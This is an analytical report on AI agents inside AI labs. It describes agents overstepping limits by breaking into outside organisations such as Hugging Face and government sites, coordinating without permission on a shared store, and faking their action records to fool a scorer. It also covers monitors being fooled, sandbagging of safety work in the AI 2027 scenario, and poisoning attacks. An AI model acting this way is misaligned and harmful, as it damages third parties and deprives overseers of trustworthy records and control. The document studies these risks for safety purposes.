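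| What the lab delegates | Examples | Where things stood in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Writing research code, producing training data | Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday |
| Review | Checking agents' work, watching for harmful behaviour | Automated monitors did most of it, and people saw a very small selection |
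| Decisions | Choosing research directions, approving large training runs and releases | People still set the overall direction and made the most consequential decisions |

Labs have a strong reason to keep automating, because the remaining human steps slow everything else down. Anthropic has reported that around 80% of the time in Claude's working sessions is spent waiting for human input. Making Claude twice as fast would then shorten a session by only 10%, whereas removing the waits would make it five times as fast. The more a lab automates, the more it gains by automating what is left, and a lab that holds back risks falling behind its rivals. Pistillo and colleagues report that labs expect to complete this automation in 2027 or 2028. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* more cautiously describes AI that builds its own successor without human help as possible soon but not inevitable.

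Anthropic reported in September that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February 2026 (Mint, *AI's role in building AI surging?*). This is the best-known figure for how much of this work has been handed to AI. Anthropic used Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, the "leads" level, the AI completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

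Anthropic based the measure on internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the lack of standard methods and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. Moderate errors would not erase the large change since February, but the exact percentage is less certain.

In their summary, Pistillo and colleagues treat the 26% as a sign that labs increasingly hand high-level decisions, including safety assessments, to agents. In their more cautious detailed account, they find that decision-making is the least advanced part of handoff and that people still control the consequential choices about whether to proceed. The definition of AL4 also leaves a person to supervise, correct and approve the work. The rise to 26% is therefore good evidence that agents do more of the work, but it is evidence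 of delegated decisions only if human approval has become a formality.

A misaligned AI could gradually gain influence over a lab's decisions. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and the only meaningful role for humans was setting the direction. The company is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions but has not said which. A manager with forty proposals to approve in an afternoon may sign them all without reviewing them carefully, and the lab's records would still show that a human made each decision.

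### What people still review

Mint's account also supports Apollo's figures on review. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and after further automated checks about 50 of these, or one in 2,000, go to people. Since the monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, the agents must produce between 50 million and 100 million a week. People therefore read about one transcript per 1 million to 2 million produced.

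These numbers are less alarming than they seem. The 50 are the cases that the automated checks rank highest, so they should be far more informative than a random sample. A separate monitor examines every action before the agent carries it out. In August it checked more than a billion decisions and blocked roughly 21,000, or about one in 47,000. All these figures cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

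Safety depends more on whether the automated checks send people the right transcripts than on how many transcripts people read. There is little evidence about how well this process works. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic has not extensively evaluated the stages where AI summarises flagged transcripts and people review them. OpenAI has left reliability standards for its human reviewers to future work. Both companies have let outsiders test some of their automated monitors, but nobody has published a comparable test of their human reviewers.

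A sudden rise in flags could also overwhelm the reviewers. If one incident produced 5,000 cases for human review, a team that read 50 a week would take 100 weeks to read them all, though reviewers would surely work faster in an emergency and might resolve hundreds of similar cases with one explanation. Agents can also keep working while people review the cases. In one OpenAI incident in September 2026, a person began reviewing the case within 18 minutes, and the run continued for another two and a half hours.

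### The misalignment cycle

Apollo is most concerned about a misaligned model helping to build its successor. The model influences the successor's training, and the successor comes out misaligned too. The first model also helps to test the successor and misses or conceals the fault. The lab then gives the successor more work and more access, and the successor helps to build the next model. Pistillo and colleagues call this the "misalignment cycle". Each model is more capable than the last, so the potential for harm grows even if the fault stays the same.

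The risk of a hidden fault depends heavily on the lab's tests. For example, if training gives each new model a 10% chance of a serious fault, and the lab catches and repairs four faults in five, each model has a 2% chance of a new hidden fault. If models inherit nothing from one another, the fifth model has the same 2% risk as the first.

Now assume that every hidden fault passes to all later models and that the tests never catch an inherited fault. The chance that the fifth model has a hidden fault is

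1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%,

and it keeps rising with each generation. But if the tests catch inherited faults as often as new ones, the risk for the fifth model is only about 2.4%, and it hardly rises after that. Inheritance does little damage on its own as long as each generation faces a fresh and equally effective test. The cycle becomes dangerous when the model that passes on the fault also helps to judge the result.

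Charnock and colleagues propose that labs disclose more about how their models are related and which ones influence later models, so that outsiders could trace how behaviour passes from one model to the next. A lab could also avoid using earlier models to run the final tests, but that becomes harder as the tests grow too large and complex for people to run without AI.

Pistillo and colleagues say the danger does not depend on AI rapidly improving itself, though rapid self-improvement would leave people less time to notice a fault. Clymer and colleagues call their own accounts of such improvement "speculative hypotheses" and are highly uncertain whether it will occur.

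### Reasons to doubt the inside route

To do extreme harm from inside a lab, an AI must have aims that persist from one task to the next. There is some reason to doubt that today's agents do, because an agent typically receives instructions, completes a task and carries little over to the next one. Much of the bad behaviour that researchers record is also confined to a single task, such as exploiting a loophole to get a better score, rather than part of a months-long effort to undermine a lab.

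The reply is that an AI does not need to remember an aim if its weights produce the same tendency every time. A thousand employees who each pad their expenses can cost a company a great deal without conspiring. Similarly, thousands of agents could each make training data or advice slightly worse. This reply is weaker for harms that require many different steps in order, such as copying the weights out of the lab and keeping them running elsewhere. Small distortions like these also do not add up to a catastrophe by themselves. Some later model would have to pursue an aim persistently, or people would have to put a badly flawed model in charge of something dangerous.

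A misaligned AI may also lack the skill to steer the training of its successor in secret. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who summarises METR's November assessment of the company as finding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Steering training in secret is harder than contributing to it openly, because the result also has to satisfy the staff.

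But spoiling work often takes less skill than doing it well. An agent that could never design a good safety experiment might still ruin one, and any agent that can write a good summary can write a misleading one. The limits on models' skill may also be temporary. METR found that Anthropic was developing its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Lack of skill is therefore a reason to expect less harm from today's models, but a much weaker reason to expect less from those of 2028.

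The last doubt is whether the failures would go unnoticed, because a long campaign gives a lab many chances to catch it. If each harmful step had just a 1% chance of discovery, and the chances were independent, the lab would have about a 63% chance of detecting a campaign of 100 steps (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) and about a 95% chance of detecting one of 300. One clear discovery could be enough, because the lab could then examine every agent that runs on the same weights. Clymer and colleagues also think growing automation is unlikely to surprise developers, since they can track how much work their agents do.

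The chances to catch harm are unlikely to be independent, however. Pistillo and colleagues point out that automated monitors may share blind spots with the agents they watch, so a monitor that misses a certain kind of harm once may miss it every time. It is also easier to track how much work agents do than whether they do it faithfully. In 2026, standard alignment tests failed to distinguish models in regular use from ones that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned, including one known as "Hacker-Opus". The researchers knew which models were misaligned because they had trained them that way. A lab testing its own new model doesn't have that knowledge, and may mistake a real warning for an ordinary bug.

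## What have AI systems inside labs done so far?

In 2026 several labs disclosed that their AI agents had broken into the systems of outside organisations. In the largest case, about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the best-documented cases, the agents seem to have been cheating at a test or pursuing it far too hard, and the lab had failed to seal off the test. This is very different from planning to escape or take power. But OpenAI's agents also worked together without permission and kept going for days before OpenAI noticed, and a misaligned AI inside a lab would have to do the same.

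### What METR found at four labs

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the models Anthropic had deployed as of summer 2025 would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally between 16 February and 16 March had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts). The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do and how staff used and monitored them.

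When progress was easy to check, the agents could finish software projects that take human experts days or weeks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives the example of rebuilding a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. The agents did much worse on tasks that called for strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an opponent, all of which an agent would need to stay hidden from staff who were looking for it.

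METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped limits to finish the work or to look as if they had. METR knew of no agent that had taken an extreme step to gain long-term power, except in artificial scenarios.

To test how much opportunity a misaligned agent would have, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of one, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught this almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. The most advanced models have to reason in words to solve hard problems, so a lab that reads their chains of thought can see the equivalent of those notes.

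METR concluded that AI agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running once the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

METR acknowledges that it made compromises in producing the report. Any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its non-public information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and left. Participants could redact or anonymise information they had shared, and METR mentioned this only where it thought the redaction was highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to the assessment. However, the companies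 had no right to approve the final text, and METR calls this an improvement on earlier arrangements.

METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. Pistillo and colleagues, writing in November, still relied on the first report.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can break into software. In each task the agent must retrieve a flag, a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full abilities, so it left off the safeguards it puts on its public products. Some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but the ones that did most of the damage ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, without internet access, although all of them could fetch software from a shared internal store.

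Some of the tasks may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of them had never been solved by any of the company's models. On 8 July a stuck agent left a request for help in the shared store. Other agents found it and replied, and the store became a message board.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research later investigated on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports roughly 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. The agents divided up the work, and one handed out hundreds of assignments. Some volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own tasks, because the results would help the others.

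The agents reached the internet through flaws in the shared store. They found login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed, and used further flaws to get deeper into the company's systems. By the afternoon of 11 July about 700 agents were taking part. OpenAI's technical report says they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

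Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack went beyond their task. According to OpenAI, one wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO". A few refused to take part, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical". Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, METR found that more than 90% quickly joined in.

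### What the agents were after

In its first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to obtain the test's solutions. METR found that they did so mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred from it that the scoring program would also check whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way.

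OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check. The agents could have passed by submitting their flags, so the attack gained them nothing.

The same mistaken belief led some agents to tamper with the records of their own actions. METR found faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, all of them apparently small trials. In the cases it saw, the agents reasoned about deceiving the automated scorer, never people. METR could not rule out that it had missed more skilful tampering. A record altered to fool a scorer would also mislead a human who relied on it later.

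OpenAI traced part of this behaviour to its own training, though nobody set out to build a model that would form a group and attack another company. During a run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and the training rewarded them for it. Unauthorised communication between agents also rose. OpenAI believes this began as a side effect of training agents to cooperate on shared tasks.

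### How long it took to notice

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem earlier. OpenAI's technical report gives this sequence:

- On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note in the shared store, asking other agents for a missing file.
- By 26 May agents were using a flaw in the store to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access.
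- On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the store as a message board, but the on-call team advised that nobody needed to stop the run.
- On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the store. OpenAI discovered that they had gained administrator control of it, took it offline, tightened its settings and resumed testing on 7 July.

The leaders of the July response did not understand what the messages between agents meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes them as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. By the earlier criterion of what a lab knew or could have known, this was partly incaution.

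Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring detected the attack before OpenAI noticed it. Hugging Face still did not know whose agents were responsible when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. Its staff wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the safeguards on commercial models blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on their own machines.

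Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents had also attacked its own networks and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. A security alert on 19 July finally led to a wider investigation. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July. It also locked away the research model's weights and halted part of its training.

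OpenAI says its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, though it is easier to catch a known attack in hindsight than to recognise a new kind as it happens. OpenAI already had chain-of-thought monitors in July but had not applied them to these tests.

The episode largely fits METR's judgement from the spring. Hundreds of agents did work that nobody had approved, and OpenAI did not start a full investigation until 11 days after the first message on the rebuilt board. That is close to a rogue deployment, although OpenAI had launched the agents. The agents did little to make it last. They set off alerts, and the attack faded on 12 July when a large share of them, including the main coordinators, reached the end of their runs.

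METR's investigation had limits. The team spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope and could redact non-public details. The team could not question the research model, and it relied on AI agents that it calls "often-unreliable" to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. The investigation did not cover whether the attack was part of a broader pattern. One of the investigators, in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get".

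### Four break-ins by Claude

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during tests. In September the company disclosed a fourth case, from January. All four happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left internet access on.

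| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | Broke into a third party's system and reached someone's personal information | Took the system to be part of the exercise |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with the same name as its fictional target and reached a database of customer or business records | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
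| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's systems | Concluded that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |

A badly built test contributed a lot to the earliest case. CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says* reports that Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, so it could no longer solve the task. It tried to quit eight times, but a configuration problem prevented it. It looked for another way to get the flag only after these attempts failed.

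Anthropic at first thought these incidents were closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. On 9 September Anthropic revised that view. It now saw "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and "recklessness", in which it keeps trying to solve the task even if that could cause harm.

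Experiments on the Mythos 5 transcript prompted much of this change. Researchers restarted the model at various points and edited the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the earlier part of the run were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The internal research model's restraint also began to look like luck, because it continued its attack in most reruns.

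The Mythos 5 case also shows that a lab can read a model's entire chain of thought and still reach the wrong conclusion if that reasoning is skewed. When Anthropic tested a new set of monitors on the transcript, they raised no alarm because they classified the environment as simulated, based on the model's reasoning. Another set of monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

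Such break-ins were rare. Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 runs and found six that led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. In these runs, Anthropic had told the model to hack something, and the company thinks similar behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. It later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, although the search relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company found no case of a model breaking out of Anthropic's own test environments to reach outside systems. Anthropic has since agreed to let METR investigate the four break-ins independently.

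### Smaller cases and other labs

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed a set of milder incidents from its tests and internal use. They matter because many began with ordinary tasks rather than hacking exercises. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* describes several. Claude Mythos Preview was working on a scientific analysis when a university's online tool returned an error. The model found a security flaw in the university's website and exploited it to run the calculation on the site's server. An unreleased research model could not open a practice version of a government form, so it went to the real agency's website and submitted the form there.

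Claude Haiku 4.5 invented a sighting in an unsolved murder case and sent it to Philadelphia police. The police system treated the message as spam, and no detective saw it. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* adds that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the US State Department's website.

Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact", Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. But the White House called them "unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems" and required AI companies to notify the parties affected by such incidents. According to ITmedia, Anthropic decided to cut off internet access in all its internal tests until it had confirmed that its safeguards and monitoring worked.

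Other labs have had incidents too. Pistillo and colleagues cite an 18 September Reuters story, based on Wall Street Journal reporting, that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. They also cite BBC reports that an OpenAI agent had "infiltrated" an Australian government website and that Meta had said its AI had hacked another company. According to The Insider, OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents also interacted in unintended ways with the websites of American agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. Because several companies were involved, a flaw specific to one lab's training or test partner is unlikely to explain all the incidents.

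### What experiments add

Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise in which no permitted method could succeed. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. Before doing so, the newer models always stated, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so nobody knows how often they would take such actions against a real target.

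OpenAI measured how often a model attacked the surrounding infrastructure during the ExploitGym test. The rate fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. How a lab sets up a model can therefore greatly change how dangerous it is. Labs often remove these protections to measure what a model can do, which makes the model most dangerous during testing.

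An earlier experiment suggests that cheating can lead to wider misalignment. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes an Anthropic paper from November 2025 on reward hacking, where a model finds an unintended way to score well. Researchers trained an experimental model on real coding environments used in Claude's development. It began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to. According to the headline, it hid dangerous intent 70% of the time, but that figure is for the experimental model and is not an estimate of how often released models do so.

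In 2026 Anthropic published case studies that resemble a lab's own work more closely. Agents altered records, hid a change to code, mislabelled a transcript and coached a person acting on their behalf. In some cases the model pursued a motive of its own against the user's instructions, such as protecting another model or influencing an evaluation. Researchers designed these scenarios, so the case studies show what a model can do but are weak evidence of how often it would behave this way in practice. METR gave little weight to staged demonstrations in its own assessment.

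Standard alignment tests, as mentioned earlier, failed to pick out "Hacker-Opus" and other deliberately misaligned models. How much a clean result is worth depends on how often a misaligned model would also pass. Suppose that 10% of new models are misaligned and that 95% of sound models pass the tests. If only 10% of misaligned models pass, the chance that a model which passes is misaligned is

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 1.2%.

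If 90% of misaligned models pass, the chance is about 9.5%, barely lower than before the test. The "Hacker-Opus" result suggests that labs may be closer to the second case than the first.

### Cheating, or a plan against the developer?

The incidents of 2026 could be cases of agents cheating at their tasks or early signs of agents working against their developers. We would expect the agents to behave differently in each case.

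| | If agents are cheating at a task | If agents are working against the developer | What investigators found in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happens | Mostly on tasks that are very hard or impossible | In easy, routine work too | 93% of the tasks discussed on OpenAI's message board were ones its models had never solved |
| Whom the agents deceive | The scorer | The staff | In the tampering that METR saw, agents wanted to fool the scorer |
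| What they do with new access | Look for answers, or clues about the scoring | Copy their weights, secure computing power or weaken oversight | OpenAI's agents looked for clues, but also collected credentials and access for later use |
| When it ends | When the task ends | Only when the lab finds and stops it | The Hugging Face attack faded as agents' runs ended |

Most of this evidence supports cheating as the explanation. Anthropic likewise found no sign in its four cases that Claude had goals beyond the assigned task, coordinated with other agents or tried to evade oversight. If cheating is the whole explanation, serious incidents should become rarer as labs seal off their test environments, remove impossible tasks and reward agents for stopping when they are stuck. OpenAI and Anthropic have begun making these changes.

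A capable agent with a long-term plan would avoid attracting attention, so it might not appear in these records. That makes the lack of known plots weaker evidence than it seems. But a long, well-hidden plan seems unlikely for the agents that METR assessed in the spring, because they were poor at stealth and had to reason in words to solve hard problems. This argument will weaken if later models get better at stealth or can do more without writing out their reasoning.

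Cheating can also be dangerous without any hidden plan. On OpenAI's message board, some agents stopped working on their own tasks and started gathering credentials, computing power and access that might be useful to the group. A power-seeking AI would want the same things, but these agents wanted them in order to get a better score. If this tendency is general, it should also appear in ordinary work whenever an agent gets stuck, and it should do more damage as agents become more capable and gain wider access. Anthropic's October cases fit that prediction, though the harm was slight. In a lab's own research, an agent that faked the result of a safety experiment to finish it would mislead the staff as badly as one that meant to sabotage the work.

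## How does one route open another?

One route to extreme harm can open another, and in most cases the second can also open the first. For example, OpenAI's staff did not act on several warnings before July 2026, which helped misbehaving agents reach Hugging Face.

### Careless labs are easier to rob and to fool

A lab in a hurry tends to cut several safeguards at once, because they all take time. The managers who gave Alder's safety team a week instead of three months would probably also refuse to cap outgoing data or keep the weights on an isolated network. Putting Alder on customers' servers gave thieves many more places to look for the weights. The lack of monitoring on those servers let misaligned copies spread and would have helped a spy just as much.

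A lab can guard its weights well and still test its models badly, because it loses money when a rival steals a model, while a hidden flaw may cost it nothing for years.

### A theft adds a developer

A company or state that builds on a stolen model becomes a new developer of very capable AI. It knows the model less well than the lab did and may also guard it less well. If a lab protects Alder at SL3 and the company that steals it has only SL2, a crime syndicate that could not steal Alder from the lab might be able to steal it from the company.

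Each new developer also makes agreement harder. Clymer and colleagues argue that slowing the spread of dangerous abilities gives labs time to establish safety practices before more developers reach the frontier. They treat both theft of a model and its escape as forms of this spread, and want labs to have security that stops both. They concede that wider access can strengthen defences and keep power from concentrating in a few hands.

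### Help from inside, and harm from outside

An AI that copies itself out of a lab takes its weights outside the lab's security. The owner of the machines where the copy runs, or a hacker who breaks into them, could then steal the weights.

A misaligned AI could also help a human thief directly. It might leave a security hole unrepaired or dismiss an alert, perhaps because the theft would put a copy of it beyond the lab's reach. Investigators who caught the thief might never suspect the AI. Nobody has reported such a case, and the agents that METR assessed in the spring of 2026 were poor at the stealth this would require. But an agent can also help a thief unintentionally. If Alder switches off a slow security check to finish a job on time, anyone can exploit the gap.

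Outsiders can also make a model misaligned. A lab can limit how much data leaves its network, but it has to bring in vast amounts for training. An attacker who couldn't steal a terabyte of weights might still slip in training examples that teach the model to misbehave when a certain phrase appears in its input. The harm would then come from the lab's own model, running on the lab's chips.

### Hacking skill for hire

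Only a few states can assemble a large team of expert hackers, and labs' security levels rest on that fact. AI with strong hacking skill could change it. On the assumptions used earlier for a stolen model, 50 agents cost about $1,150 a day to run, so 1,000 agents would cost

20 × $1,150 = $23,000 a day,

or about $700,000 a month. If each agent matched one professional hacker, a criminal group could afford a workforce as large as the one that the draft SL5 standard is meant to withstand.

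The agents would help criminals most with methods that need only software skill, since they could not bribe an engineer or walk into a data centre. Some of the methods that RAND's experts thought feasible for states but not for criminals may therefore become feasible for criminals too. Criminals might still lack the years of preparation that a state could put into an attack.

A group that wanted to use AI to steal model weights would need a good hacking model without working safeguards, which it could download or steal. One published or stolen model could therefore help thieves steal another. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organization, said it was unclear which of RAND's classes of attacker AI agents belong to. It judged that Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet secure against current agents and so did not deserve a rating of SL3, one of RAND's security levels, though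 they might be better at protecting the weights alone.

Labs can also use AI to find and close security holes before attackers find them, usually with a better model than any thief can download. They keep that advantage only if they can trust the model with their security. A lab that fears thieves may give its most capable AI control of its defences, which is the access a misaligned AI would need.

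### What a theft does to the race

A theft may also make the victim less careful. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, when two teams know each other's capability, the leader chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is the enmity between the teams. Their teams cannot steal, so applying the formula to theft means adding an assumption of one's own, that a theft acts as a sudden cut in the lead. With enmity at 0.5, a theft that cuts the lead from 0.4 to 0.1 lowers the leader's safety level from

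0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 to 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2.

The risk of disaster rises from 20% to 80%, although nothing about the leader's technology has changed. The result rests on several assumptions:

- **The leader knows about the theft.** If it notices nothing, it stays at 0.8. The thief can then win with a safety level of just under 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, so the risk is slightly over 30%. Oddly, the theft does less harm if it stays secret. But the model assumes that a thief gets as much safety from its precautions as the leader does, and a thief who knows little about the stolen model may get much less.
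- **No other team is close behind.** If a third team already trailed by 0.1, the leader would have chosen 0.2 without any theft. OpenAI and Anthropic were roughly level in November 2026, so a theft from either might change less than the example suggests, unless the victim minds a foreign state's success more than a rival company's.
- **The thief's gain lasts.** Stolen weights raise a team's skill at building AI only if they speed up research. Otherwise the lead grows back as the lab trains newer models.
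- **Enmity stays the same.** A theft would probably increase it. At an enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety level would fall to 0.125.
- **The teams cannot make a deal.** Each chooses once, and then the race is over.

Without the last assumption, a theft might lead rivals to negotiate. Suppose the teams agree that the leader will take every precaution and the second team will stand aside. The leader's success is then certain, which is worth 1 to the leader and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 to the second team. The table compares these payoffs with those from racing.

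| Expected payoff, with enmity at 0.5 | Before the theft (lead 0.4) | After the theft (lead 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Leader, if both race | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Leader, if both keep the agreement | 1 | 1 |
| Second team, if both race | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Second team, if both keep the agreement | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second team, if it secretly breaks the agreement | About 0.6 | About 0.9 |

After the theft, an agreement is worth four times as much to each side. It adds 0.8 to the leader's payoff instead of 0.2, and 0.4 to the second team's instead of 0.1. But the second team's gain from cheating also grows from 0.1 to 0.4, because it is less far behind. A theft therefore gives rivals more reason to negotiate but less reason to trust each other. They are most likely to reach a deal if both take the danger seriously, neither expects to pull ahead soon, and each can check what the other is doing.

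Threats might restrain states that do not trust each other. Hendrycks and colleagues describe "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states hold back from a bid for AI dominance because rivals would sabotage it, by cyberattack or even by striking data centres. They compare this to nuclear deterrence and want states to make their data centres more transparent and their threats clear. A theft could strengthen this deterrence, because a state whose model weights have just been stolen knows that the thief can get into its systems and might have damaged them. The theft could also provoke the victim into striking first.

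### *AI 2027*, a story with all three routes

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, April 2025) is the fullest published story of how the routes combine. It imagines the arrival of superhuman AI month by month. Because it is a scenario, its events are not evidence that the same will happen in reality, even though its authors judged in August 2026 that AI was progressing at roughly 70–90% of the story's pace. It is useful for seeing how one failure might lead to another and where people could have stepped in.

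The leading American company, OpenBrain, builds a series of models named Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on, and uses them to speed up its own research. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is about six months behind in mid-2026. OpenBrain protects its model weights at security level SL3, which is far too weak to stop a state. In January 2027 it has Agent-2, which can triple the pace of its research, and China steals the model in February.

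Carelessness at OpenBrain helped make this weight theft possible. Its executives had already considered what would happen if China took a model, yet they built a more valuable one before they could protect it. Security at SL4 or SL5, or a decision to hold Agent-2 back until that security was ready, might have prevented the theft. The government demands stronger protection after it sees what Agent-2 can do, but too late to stop the theft.

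The response to the theft creates a new weakness. The President orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage because China has hardened its main data centre. Military and intelligence staff join OpenBrain's security team, and everyone who works on the models must get a security clearance. OpenBrain also sidelines or dismisses some people who sympathise with AI safety, for fear that they will leak, and so loses some of the people most likely to notice a misaligned model. It could have avoided this by giving independent safety researchers clearances and protecting their right to report concerns.

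By September 2027 the misaligned AI, Agent-4, is working inside OpenBrain. The company has trained it mainly to succeed at hard tasks, and has reliably rewarded honesty only where the answers could be checked. Agent-4 quietly does poor work on the safety research most likely to expose it, and plans to build Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's aims instead of the company's. It doesn't try to escape, because it can gain more by staying.

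OpenBrain has also put Agent-4 in charge of its cybersecurity, partly because it fears another Chinese theft. The threat of theft therefore gives the AI inside the lab more power. A weaker but better-understood system, with people checking its work, would have been safer. Agent-4 also reasons in a form that people cannot follow, and *AI 2027* acknowledges that misalignment would be much easier to notice if models still reasoned mostly in honest English.

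OpenBrain catches some of the signs anyway. An older model, Agent-3, finds that Agent-4 does better at some safety tasks when researchers add random noise to it, as if the noise were disrupting an effort to sabotage the work. Other tests suggest that Agent-4 often thinks about deception and takeover. The safety team wants to shelve it and have Agent-3 design a more transparent successor. But the evidence is circumstantial, and DeepCent is only two months behind. The story then splits into two endings, depending on what a committee of company and government representatives decides.

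In the first ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. OpenBrain is now incautious by the criterion of what a lab knew or could have known, because its leaders have seen the warnings and overridden them. The misaligned AIs gain more and more authority, and in 2030 they kill nearly everyone.

The theft made it harder for OpenBrain to stop and repair Agent-4's flaw, which came from OpenBrain's own training. Lifland, one of the story's authors, explains in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that China was still close behind at the time of the vote because of the theft. Without it, the nearest competitors might have been American companies, whose models trailed OpenBrain's by about six months in July. The government could have ordered those companies to wait, but to make DeepCent wait it would have needed an agreement with China that both sides could verify.

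### When the leader slows down

In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain first stops Agent-4's copies from sharing a memory, which makes it hard for them to keep their lies consistent. It then brings in outside researchers, who uncover the deception, and it shuts Agent-4 down. OpenBrain builds Safer-1, which is still misaligned but whose reasoning people can read. Safer-1 speeds up research about 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, so OpenBrain loses its lead.

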